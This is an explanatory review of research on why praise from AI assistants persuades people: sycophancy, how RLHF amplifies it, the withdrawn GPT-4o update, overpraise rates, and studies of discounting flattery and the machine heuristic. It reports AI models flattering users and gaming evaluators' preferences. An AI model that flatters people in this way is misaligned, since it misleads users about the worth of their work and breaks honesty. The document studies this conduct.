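# Perceived machine objectivity and the persuasiveness of praise from AI assistants

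## The claim that people believe AI praise because machines seem neutral

People tend to discount praise from someone who has a reason to please them. A researcher who shows a friend a half-finished idea and hears "this is brilliant" will usually dismiss it. The same researcher gets the same response from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude and starts planning the paper. One explanation is that people think a machine has no stake in their feelings, so they take its praise as a judgment of the work.

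AI assistants readily praise their users' work. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Myra Cheng, who studies how chatbots affirm their users, says that people who ask for help with code or prose are told, "Wow, your code or your writing is amazing." In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, suggests that sycophancy may be particularly harmful when it comes from a computer because users subconsciously view computers as more objective than people. Turner was commenting to a journalist and reported no experiment, but his claim is specific enough to test.

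### Sycophancy, praise and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than is warranted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for replies that affirm a user's stance against the facts or sound judgment, and mentions in a footnote that others include excessive praise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts sycophancy by whether the assistant affirms a false fact (such as Sydney being the capital of Australia), a shaky judgment or an emotion.

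Agreement, emotional validation and praise often occur together, but any one can occur without the others. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a reviewer misread her paper and that she is furious, then shares her rebuttal. The chatbot agrees with her if it replies "yes, the reviewer misread it", validates her emotion if it says "anyone would be angry", and praises her work if it says "this is a superb rebuttal". It could also tell her she is wrong about the reviewer while lavishly praising her prose. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes this kind of distinction in experiments on language models, counting an echoed wrong answer and exaggerated praise of the user as separate behaviours.

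Flattery is praise given whether or not the work deserves it, so it can be true. Someone who calls every idea brilliant will be right about the brilliant ones, but the hearer learns nothing because the praise would have come anyway. This definition leaves out motive, which is central to flattery between people. Du and colleagues describe human flattery as a strategic act that serves the flatterer's interests, and they point out that an AI system has no such interests in the ordinary sense.

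Whether praise is excessive depends on who did what. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of congratulating someone on adding 5 and 5, which is kind if the person is a child but odd if they are a mathematics professor. The researchers score how much praise a reply contains (P) and estimate how much the situation warrants (W), where W rises as the contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. Excess praise is P − W, or zero if the reply praises less than the situation warrants. In one test, a user with the persona of a teacher submitted a meaningless sentence, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited it with a "poetic, contemplative quality".

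### Why assistants flatter

Much of AI assistants' tendency to praise users comes from how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers ask people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant toward replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters prefer replies that tell them they are right, the reward model learns to score such replies highly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits quirks of its evaluators to seem better without improving.

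Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2024. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the 2024 study as finding that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that training models to satisfy such preferences sometimes made them agree with users instead of being truthful.

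Shapira and colleagues have since worked out when RLHF makes an assistant more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies. Each possible reply either agrees with the user or corrects them. When β is small, training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

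Suppose the untrained model agrees half the time and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. The trained model would then agree 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% with β = 2. If the untrained model agreed only 1% of the time, the trained model would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1. This fits the paper's observation that the amplification nearly vanishes where the untrained model is confident of its own answer.

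The sycophancy results concern agreement with false beliefs, which is a different behaviour from praise. But the underlying theorem covers any measurable feature of a reply, so if raters reward compliments, compliments will become more common for the same reason.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days in April 2025. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

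OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the good results. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. The test users may well have liked the update partly because it flattered them, in which case asking them whether they liked it could not have exposed the problem.

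The belief that a chatbot has no motive is therefore about half right. The program has no promotion to win and no friendship to protect, but its training favoured replies that pleased people, and the company behind it gains when users come back. In a lawsuit of 14 October 2026, Kris Mayes, the attorney general of Arizona, alleged that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. No court has ruled on the allegation. Pressure to please makes praise a less reliable sign of merit, whether it comes from the speaker or from the process that shaped the speaker's words.

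Developers say they have been reducing sycophancy. OpenAI's own tests put sycophantic replies at 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5, according to UNN's *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans*, but GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures may not reflect newer models. Transluce, an outside nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Anthropic made sycophancy one of the subjects of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5. On 29 October 2026, Tom's Guide reports, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to cut "excessively flattering" language for people on the free and cheapest plans, but did not change the main model for higher-paying subscribers. The update suggests that OpenAI still saw a problem.

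Outside measurements are less encouraging. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions but 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning questions, compared with 53.9% for GPT-5.4 on moral reasoning. New research ideas also lack an answer key, so they are probably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, although the study did not test them. The exact percentages depend on how "excessive" is defined. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies without special training agreed only moderately with the researchers (average kappa 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

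*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Vladimir Gubailovsky for the Russian site TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three grew stronger, including sycophancy. This need not contradict OpenAI, since a model can stop endorsing delusions and keep giving compliments.

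### The explanation in four steps

None of this explains why anyone believes the praise. The explanation from perceived neutrality runs as follows:

1. People hold a general belief that machines are neutral, a mental shortcut that researchers call the machine heuristic.
2. Talking to a chatbot triggers that belief.
3. The belief removes the motive discount, which is the reduction in how much praise changes a belief when the hearer sees a reason to praise other than merit.
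4. The praise therefore changes what the user believes about the idea more than it otherwise would.

The chain can break at any of these points. People might think of calculators and thermometers as neutral without extending that view to a chatbot that opens its reply with "Wow". They might also accept that a chatbot has no motive to flatter them but think it has no taste, so they would stop discounting its praise as insincere and still give it little weight.

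Vennemeyer and colleagues state, citing two earlier studies, that users generally do not perceive praise from AI as strategically motivated. This supports the third step, but less than it seems to, because a user who has never wondered about the chatbot's motives would also report no strategic motive, even if she did not see machines as neutral judges. The explanation requires users to believe that the chatbot is objective. This perceived objectivity is how neutral and unbiased a person judges a source to be, whatever the source is really like.

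If the explanation is right, three things should follow.

If this claim is right, the same praise should have more influence when people think an AI wrote it. Experimenters can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing only what they tell participants about who wrote it. But telling participants that an AI wrote the praise may suggest wide knowledge or shallow understanding as well as neutrality. A positive result could therefore come from perceived expertise, and a null result could come from opposing effects that cancel out.

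Praise should also have more influence on people who see its source as objective. Perceived objectivity would then be a moderator, a variable associated with a larger or smaller effect but not shown to cause the difference. It matters a good deal whether people are asked about objectivity before or after the praise, because someone who has just enjoyed a compliment may decide that its source is a fair judge. In that case, the compliment's effect would have led to the perceived objectivity.

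Finally, lowering perceived objectivity should reduce the influence of the praise. An experimenter could tell half the participants that developers train assistants on ratings that favour pleasing replies, then show everyone the same compliment. This is the most demanding prediction because the experimenter changes the supposed cause instead of just observing it. The experimenter would need to check that the warning lowered perceived objectivity, since otherwise the experiment would not test the explanation. If perceived objectivity fell but the praise influenced people as much as before, that result would count against the explanation, at least for that kind of praise.

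### Trust and influence

All three predictions concern influence, which is how far a message changes people's beliefs, intentions or actions. Trust is how reliable or honest people rate a source when asked. The words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but one can be high while the other is low.

A hypothetical postdoc who has read about sycophancy rates her chatbot 2 out of 7 for honesty on a survey. That evening, she describes a grant idea to it, having privately put the chance of success at 30%. The chatbot calls the idea exceptional. She raises her estimate to 45% and drops her plan to run the idea past a sceptical colleague. The praise influenced her considerably even though her trust stayed low, and the survey would not have measured that influence.

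Experiments can measure both belief and trust. The live-chat study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) separately measured how right people thought they were in a conflict and how much they trusted the chatbot. Sycophancy raised the self-rating by 1.06 points, and trust in the chatbot's performance and in its morality by about 0.3 points each. Assuming the scales are comparable, belief rose more than three times as much as trust. Trust still rose, so these people were not following a chatbot they distrusted, as the postdoc was. They were also getting advice about a quarrel, which is quite different from praise for an idea.

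Ratings and influence can also diverge in the opposite direction. Du and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Eun-Ju Lee on computers that flatter, titled *I like you, but I won't listen to you*. So a warning that lowers a chatbot's honesty ratings may not change its influence, and a study that measures only the ratings cannot show whether it did.

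## Why praise from a friend is discounted

Perceived neutrality can explain why a chatbot's praise is persuasive only if people discount praise from one another. If they fully believed every compliment from a friend, a chatbot would gain nothing by seeming neutral. So it matters how a listener infers "my idea is good" from "she praised my idea", and how much people actually discount praise when they can see another reason for it.

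A friend may praise an idea because it is good, because she is fond of the person who had it, or because she wants to end the conversation. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the discounting principle, which holds that people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when another plausible cause is present. Fondness alone could explain the friend's compliment, so the compliment is weaker evidence that the idea is good. Kelley also described the opposite effect, augmentation, in which people infer that a cause must have been strong if it produced an event despite something working against it. Praise from a rival who would rather see the idea fail therefore counts for more than the same praise from a friend.

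In a 1978 paper on how listeners explain what speakers say, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. A speaker has a knowledge bias if her view of the matter is wrong or one-sided, and a reporting bias if she knows better but is unwilling to say so. A friend from another field has a knowledge bias if she calls an idea brilliant because she has never seen the five papers that already tried it. If she knows those papers and calls the idea brilliant anyway, she has a reporting bias.

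When people discount a friend's praise because of the friend's motives, they mostly suspect reporting bias, meaning that the friend isn't saying what they really think. Seeing a chatbot as neutral removes that suspicion, but not the worry about knowledge bias, meaning that the chatbot may have a skewed view of what it is praising.

### How far praise should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the false-praise rate matters. Let q be the probability the hearer gives to the idea being good before anyone comments on it. Let t be the probability that the source praises the idea if it is good, and s the false-praise rate, which is the probability that the source praises it if it is bad. After hearing praise, the hearer should believe that the idea is good with probability

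qt / (qt + (1 − q)s)

The top line is the chance that the idea is good and gets praise, and the bottom line is the chance that it gets praise at all.

If a researcher has 100 ideas and 20 are good, then q = 0.2. If she shows them all to a kind friend who praises 95% of good ideas (t = 0.95) and 80% of bad ones (s = 0.8), the friend will praise 19 good ideas and 64 bad ones. Only 19 of the 83 praised ideas are good, so the friend's praise should raise her belief that an idea is good from 0.20 to just 0.23. If she shows the same ideas to a source she thinks is neutral, with the same t but s = 0.2, she will expect it to praise 19 good ideas and 16 bad ones, so its praise should raise her belief to 0.54. The motive discount in this example is the difference between a rise of 0.34 and a rise of 0.03.

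The friend may be a good judge of ideas whose praise reveals little of what she thinks because she is kind. Suppose she privately likes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and praises every idea she likes and three quarters of those she dislikes. She then praises 95% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones, the same rates as before. If the researcher knew that her friend privately liked the idea, her belief that it is good would rise to 0.50.

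The friend's lack of praise is more useful than her praise. If she does not praise an idea, the researcher's belief that it is good should fall from 0.20 to about 0.06, because she finds something nice to say about most ideas, good or bad. People who know that a friend is generous with praise learn to listen for a lukewarm "that's interesting".

In terms of odds, the hearer multiplies the prior odds that the idea is good by t/s. This ratio is about 1.2 for the kind friend and 4.75 for the source thought neutral. If t and s are equal, praise should not change her estimate. For example, a source that praised one idea in five at random would have a false-praise rate of 0.2, as low as the neutral judge's, but its praise would be uninformative. So a user who believes that a chatbot is neutral but cannot tell good ideas from bad ones should not raise her estimate when it praises her idea. If Kelley's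 rival praises half of good ideas and one bad idea in twenty, his ratio is 10, and his praise should raise belief from 0.20 to 0.71, even though he praises good ideas less often than the friend does.

Most people do not know a source's false-praise rate, s. Suppose the researcher thinks s is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. She should average the two values of s and then apply the formula, which gives a 0.32 probability that her idea is good. Applying the formula to each value first and averaging the results, 0.23 and 0.54, gives about 0.39, which is too high because the praise is also evidence about the source. A generous source praises more often than a strict one, so after receiving praise she should raise her probability that the source is generous from 50% to about 70%. An unexpected compliment from a stranger should therefore make her somewhat more confident in her idea, but it should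 also somewhat lower her estimate of the stranger's standards.

This example also illustrates Kelley's principle. While she is unsure about the source, praise raises her estimate to 0.32. If she then learns that the source praises nearly everyone, she should lower it back to 0.23, because she now has another explanation for the compliment.

Suppose that a chatbot's true false-praise rate is 0.8, the same as the friend's, but a user believes it is 0.2. (Finding the true rate requires showing the chatbot ideas already known to be bad.) After a compliment, she puts the probability that her idea is good at 0.54, when it should be 0.23. Her prior was right and she updated correctly, so her only mistake is her estimate of the false-praise rate. The perceived-neutrality explanation attributes this same mistake to users.

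Another user could also reach 0.54 if, like the postdoc who gave her chatbot a low honesty rating, she knows that it overpraises but doesn't think of this while reading the compliment. Correcting beliefs about chatbots should help the first user, but the second already has the right beliefs and would need a reminder when she reads the praise. Research on salespeople suggests that the second kind of failure is common.

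### When people suspect a flatterer

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. They argued that over their lives people build up persuasion knowledge, which consists of beliefs about what persuaders want, what tactics they use, how well the tactics work and whether they are fair. People draw on this knowledge when they think someone is trying to persuade them. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* showed across four studies that doing so can also make a persuader more credible. That fits the formula, since a hearer who thinks about a speaker's motives may conclude that the speaker has little reason to exaggerate.

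Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use what they know about persuasion against a salesperson only once they suspect that the salesperson's behaviour has a persuasion motive. Whether they suspect this depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. Their reasoning is that a listener first forms a quick impression ("she seems nice"), and that correcting it ("but she wants the commission") takes effort.

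Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* outline the design. A salesperson flatters a customer either before the purchase, when the motive is obvious, or after it. Some participants play the customer, who is busy with the conversation and the decision, while others only observe. When the flattery came before the purchase, both customers and observers recognized the motive and judged the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, the busy customers were less likely to think about motives, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

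Two further findings in Chen's notes support the idea that the motive has to come to mind. Busy customers became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had just reminded them of persuasion motives, but reminders of persuasion tactics in general did not have this effect. Someone who knows that flattery is a common technique may still accept a compliment if she has not thought about what this speaker wants.

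Other psychologists doubt that suspicion takes so much effort. *Impressions of impression management* gives the example "John volunteered to help paint his boss' house", from which a reader might infer that John is helpful or that he is ingratiating himself. The paper argues that people can infer the ulterior motive as spontaneously as any other trait, because they have seen such behaviour so often. Each view may hold in different cases. The motive in John's case is hard to miss, and Campbell and Kirmani also found that busy people noticed an obvious motive.

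Praise from a chatbot is more like a salesperson's compliment after the sale, when the motive is less obvious. Du and colleagues point out that people usually flatter each other within known roles, such as employee and supervisor or salesperson and customer, which help them interpret the flattery. A chatbot may shift between assistant, expert and confidant, so users can't tell from its role what it stands to gain. On Campbell and Kirmani's account, that alone could keep users from thinking of the motive, whether or not they believe machines are neutral.

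There is also evidence from research on salespeople that people discount praise too much. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004) began with written scenarios. Participants who imagined being flattered before a purchase reacted badly, which the salesperson's obvious motive justified. Those who imagined being flattered after the purchase reacted more negatively than the situation justified. Main called this a sinister attribution error, meaning that people see a bad motive where they have little reason to.

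In a field experiment with real shoppers, the timing made even less difference, and people responded simply to whether the clerk flattered them. Main then had the flattery follow a negative evaluation. By the formula, this should have helped a good deal, since a clerk who is willing to criticise presumably gives false praise less often, but shoppers responded only slightly better.

Main published related experiments with Darren Dahl and Peter Darke, in which students bought sunglasses at a kiosk on the University of British Columbia campus. According to UBC News, 102 students took part, and clerks flattered them before the purchase in one experiment and after it in another.

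Campbell and Kirmani found that customers were less suspicious than observers, whereas Main found that shoppers who received flattery were more suspicious than those who did not. These findings are compatible, because a customer can be less suspicious than an onlooker and still more suspicious than she ought to be. Neither finding means that compliments always backfire in shops. Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae* cites several earlier studies in which salespeople who complimented customers seemed more trustworthy and got them to comply more.

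### When the praise is about oneself

People who receive praise, such as a researcher whose idea is praised, are more lenient towards it than onlookers are. Roos Vonk, a social psychologist who studied this difference in the 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets are less suspicious and usually end up liking the ingratiator. Ingratiation is any behaviour meant to make someone like you, including favours and agreement as well as flattery. Often the ingratiator is not aware of it either. Both people feel that they get on well, so neither has much reason to question the behaviour.

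The broadest evidence comes from Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with how transparent the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

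Campbell and Kirmani would say that targets are lenient because they are busy. Vonk's explanation is that they want to believe the compliment because it supports a flattering view of themselves. A chatbot user is under little pressure and can take her time judging a compliment. If targets are lenient only because they are busy, she should be nearly as sceptical as an onlooker. If they are lenient because they want to believe the compliment, the extra time may not make her more sceptical.

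The gap between targets and observers may partly reflect bias in the observers. A research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016) describes four experiments in which people watched a salesperson flatter another customer's dress sense. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta argue that observers react badly even to flattery that gives no cause for suspicion, because it makes them compare themselves enviously with the person being flattered. On their account, observers who then think about the flatterer's sincerity should give a kinder explicit judgment, but their bad first impression remains underneath. If so, observers' reactions are a poor standard for how much to discount flattery, and targets seem more gullible than they are partly because observers are envious.

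Observers do not always react badly, either. Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 Italian students to imagine watching a campaign speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. In one version the candidate said he had always valued the students in the participants' own department. In another he praised the students in a different department, philosophy, and in a third he praised nobody. Participants rated the candidate highest when he praised their own department and lowest when he praised nobody. His ratings when he praised the philosophy students fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

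A second experiment, with 175 students, used the more distant groups of students and farmers. Flattery improved the candidate's ratings among both the people he flattered and those who only read about it. Suspicion of ulterior motives did not explain the effect. Praise for a whole audience in an imagined speech is milder than a personal compliment, and it may not provoke envy in the same way. Still, participants thought better of the candidate for his flattery even though they had good reason to suspect a politician seeking votes.

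Nearly all of these studies measured people's opinion of the flatterer, whereas the formula is about their opinion of the thing praised. Experiments summarised by HKUST (2010) found that flattery can leave a favourable gut feeling that outlasts bad news about the flatterer, but people can like a flatterer without believing the compliment.

*Sincere praise and flattery* tested this more directly by asking participants how reliable they found feedback from faces on a screen. They discounted flattery, rating it as less reliable than sincere praise. But they also rated it as more reliable than the feedback in a control condition, and it made them happier. Participants who scored higher on a measure of seeking praise tended to have a weaker preference for the sincere face over the flattering one (r = −0.42). This is consistent with the idea that wanting praise weakens the discount, although a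 correlation cannot show that it does.

A chatbot user is usually the only person in the conversation. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often happens in front of others, in meetings or classrooms, where bystanders may ridicule it. When a chatbot tells someone that her research proposal is exceptional, there is usually no sceptical bystander who might make her doubt it. She would lack that protection even if she had no special faith in machines.

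### Whether friends get the same treatment

The people in these experiments were responding to salespeople, an imaginary politician and faces on a screen, not to a friend's opinion of their work. The explanation from perceived neutrality depends on people heavily discounting their friends' praise, which does not follow from how they treat a clerk selling sunglasses.

People may discount a friend's praise less than a store clerk's. A friend has nothing to sell, and people are less likely to resent her affection or even notice it as a motive. She may also know more about the work than a clerk knows about what suits a customer. But friends also have a history. A researcher who has heard a friend call six earlier ideas brilliant, including two that failed within a week, has evidence about that friend's false-praise rate, whereas a shopper who has just met a clerk can go only by the clerk's role.

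The advantage of seeming neutral depends on how much people discount a friend's praise. In the worked example, the friend's praise raised the researcher's confidence in her idea to 0.23, and praise from the supposedly neutral source raised it to 0.54, a difference of 0.31. That assumed she knew how indulgent her friend was. Suppose instead that, like most people who are praised, she is too generous and acts as though her friend praises only 40% of bad ideas. The friend's praise then raises her confidence to 0.37, and the difference falls to 0.17. If she did not discount her friend's praise at all, the difference would disappear. A chatbot's praise might still mislead her badly, but so would anyone's, and her beliefs about machines would have little to do with it.

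## The belief that machines judge without bias or motive

Seeming neutral can make a chatbot's praise more persuasive only if people hold the machine heuristic, the belief that machines judge without bias or motive, and have it in mind when they read the praise. Communication researchers have studied this belief mostly with news stories, fact-checks and online bookings, so their results apply to praise only by analogy.

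### From a cue to a judgment

The idea goes back to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a book chapter about how young people decide what to believe online. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, argued that internet users rely on cues because they face more information than they can check and often cannot tell where it came from. A cue triggers a rule the user already has in memory. For instance, if a medical association endorses a web page, a reader may apply the rule that experts can be trusted and accept the page without examining its claims.

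MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media that supply cues. The machine heuristic comes under agency, which concerns who or what the user takes to be the source. When a cue on the screen shows that the source is a machine, it brings to mind the rule that machines are objective, and the user then judges the content to be good and credible. Users usually don't notice that they are applying the rule, and if asked why they believed the content, they would just say it seemed credible.

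Sundar took three conditions for this from earlier research. The person must have the cue in mind when she makes the judgment, the rule must come to mind easily, and the rule must be relevant to what she is judging. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her idea is any good might not meet the first condition if she has stopped thinking of the chatbot as a machine, or the third if she doubts that machines can judge ideas.

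Sundar proposed the heuristic to explain a result he and Clifford Nass published in 2001. They showed people identical online news stories and said that news editors, a computer, other users or the participants themselves had selected them. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. But Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, points out that the computer had no such advantage on the experiment's other measures, which included credibility and liking. The participants' favourite source was other users.

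Sundar's original rule was also too narrow to explain the power of praise. It was that a machine's choice of news "must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". This covers the political agenda an editor might have, but not a friend's wish to be kind when praising an idea. A user could be sure that a program has no politics without ever having considered whether it is trying to please her.

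Sundar expected the machine heuristic to weaken if an interface looked human. Users may then apply a different rule, based on the feeling that they are dealing with someone. He thought this rule would make emotional content more credible but would not suggest objectivity. His example was Ramona, an early online chatbot with a human appearance that was very good at getting strangers to confide in it. Today's assistants chat fluently and open their replies with "Wow", so by Sundar's account they should be rather unlikely to trigger the machine heuristic.

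### Trusting a machine with a credit card

*Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that the belief can affect what people are willing to do. In the study, 160 people looked for a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was either a machine or a human. After giving them the flight information, the agent asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give these to the machine.

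People who believed strongly that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans were more willing than other participants to give their details to a machine agent, but no more willing to give them to a human one. The believers were therefore probably not just more trusting in general. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that the kind of agent made no difference to people without the belief. The researchers measured the belief with five statements about interacting with machines, and measured willingness by asking participants what they intended to do.

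Penn State's account suggests that people trust machines because machines don't gossip or plan to use anyone's information unlawfully. Sundar warned that the people who run the machines might. A chatbot user who thinks "it has no reason to flatter me" could similarly overlook the motives of the company that trained it.

Still, the experiment does not show that neutrality makes praise persuasive. Sundar and Kim randomly assigned people to an agent but could not assign them a belief, so the belief is a moderator. Their measure of the belief also combined security with trustworthiness. A person may give a program her card number because she thinks the software is hard to break into, not because she thinks it would judge her work impartially.

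### Neutral, or just good at the job

Someone can find a machine's praise convincing because she thinks the machine is impartial, which removes the suspicion of reporting bias, or because she thinks it is competent, which removes the suspicion of knowledge bias. The perceived neutrality explanation concerns impartiality, but measures of the machine heuristic often include both beliefs.

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a scale to measure how strongly a person holds this belief, which they describe as an assumption that machines perform better than people. They surveyed 270 people with open-ended questions, used the answers to write statements for a second survey of 448, and checked the resulting structure on another 411. The final scale has seven items, which they treat as signs of the belief. The surveys also produced six groups of words that people use to describe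 machines, labelled expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Yang and Sundar treat these groups as components of the belief.

Only "fair" is plainly about neutrality. "Expert" and "efficient" are about competence, and "superfluous" and "complex" don't clearly concern either. Seeing a machine as "rigid" could make its praise more or less persuasive, since a rigid judge won't lower the standard to spare someone's feelings but may also fail to see what is good about an unusual idea. If the belief is mainly about superior performance, a person could score high on the scale because she thinks machines are extremely capable, whatever she thinks about their motives.

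Other researchers have used shorter measures. Waddell asked people whether a news story written by an algorithm must be objective and whether it must be free of bias, which are both questions about neutrality. *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022) used four statements and averaged the answers into a single score. Two statements said that a machine's work is objective and unbiased, and the other two that it is accurate and free of errors. People who thought machines were neutral mostly thought they were accurate too (Cronbach's alpha was about 0.80, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers), which makes it hard to tell which belief is responsible for an effect.

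The average participant in these studies did not hold the belief. On scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, mean agreement was 2.89 for Waddell's statements and 3.79 for Wischnewski and Krämer's. Waddell's wording was strong, and someone who disagrees that an algorithm's story "must" be objective may still think it is more objective than a person's. People may also use a mental shortcut they would reject if they saw it written down. Even so, these scores suggest that many people don't hold the belief in any strong form.

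The heuristic also has a negative version, that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied how people respond when an automated system moderates online content. Some users applied the negative version, while others applied the positive one, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. Users' political ideology, fear of AI, experience with technology and trust in other people helped predict which version they applied.

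People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. If this extends to praise, the people who most discount their friends' compliments may also be the most likely to believe a chatbot's.

The negative belief also affects trust in machines that assess evidence. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, had 291 American adults judge human or AI fact-checkers that worked in different ways. Both the positive and the negative belief predicted how much people trusted the fact-checker. A system that relied on evidence about the claim was more likely to trigger the negative belief than one that relied on typical features of fake news, although people understood the evidence-based method better. A chatbot that gives reasons for praising a research idea is also weighing evidence, so its explanation could remind some users of their doubts about a machine's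 judgment.

The effect of this belief also depends on the topic. Long et al., in *Disclosure Dilemma*, suggest that the belief that machines lack judgment and empathy can lower the credibility of AI-written messages, particularly about health, but that AI may seem less biased on controversial issues. Someone with a research idea may want both impartiality in a dispute between two schools of thought and the judgment to tell whether the question is interesting.

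### News with a machine's byline

If people apply the machine heuristic to what they read, a news story should seem more credible when they think an algorithm wrote it. Researchers have tested this many times by changing only the byline, and the results conflict. Waddell's review includes two experiments from 2017 in which journalists and the general public rated stories as higher in quality if they thought the stories were automated. In his own experiments, published in 2018, participants rated stories as less credible and newsworthy if they thought the stories were automated.

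In 2020, a meta-analysis by Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken combined 12 experiments on automated news. Waddell says it found no difference in credibility between human and machine authors, while Jia and Johnson say in *Source Credibility Matters* (2021) that it found a small advantage for human authors.

In a study by Bingjie Liu and Lewen Wei, which Waddell reviews, readers thought news was more objective when they believed a machine had written it, but saw more expertise in it when they believed the author was human. People might likewise see a chatbot's praise as more objective but less expert than a person's.

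In a 2025 experiment, Waddell tried to find out why earlier results had been inconsistent. He gave 820 Americans a short story about the weather or the stock market, with a byline naming either an algorithm or a reporter called Blake Campbell. Before reading the story, half the participants saw a notice saying whether a human or an algorithm had written it.

Participants who had not seen the notice remembered the author only about half the time, and the byline did not affect how credible they found the story. Nearly everyone who had seen the notice remembered the author, and these readers found the human's story more credible. Across all participants, the human's story scored slightly higher for credibility, at 5.24 out of 7 compared with 5.04 for the algorithm's.

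Some versions of the stories also made a political claim, for example that the high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had caused the rise in share prices. A neutral author should be most valuable here, but the machine byline did no better with these stories than with the plain ones. It also had no significant effect on how biased readers thought the story was or how much they agreed with the machine heuristic. In this experiment, the label did not reliably bring the belief to mind, so the belief could not have made the story more convincing.

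Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that a stronger machine heuristic does not always lead people to judge an AI's work more favourably. Their 480 participants read fact-checks from a human, an AI system or the two working together. The AI label evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human label, but people thought the AI's fact-checks were lower in quality and had more negative attitudes towards them. Having a human and AI work together improved perceived quality. Fact-checking is more like assessing someone's idea than weather reporting is, because a fact-checker has to reach a verdict.

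### When the belief matters and the label doesn't

An average effect near zero could hide believers who trust the machine more and sceptics who trust it less. Wischnewski and Krämer's experiment suggests that this sometimes happens. They recruited 477 people to read an article for or against gender-neutral language in German and told them that either a journalist or a news algorithm had written it. Overall, participants trusted the two authors about equally. But the algorithm gained more trust relative to the journalist among participants who believed more strongly that machines are objective and accurate.

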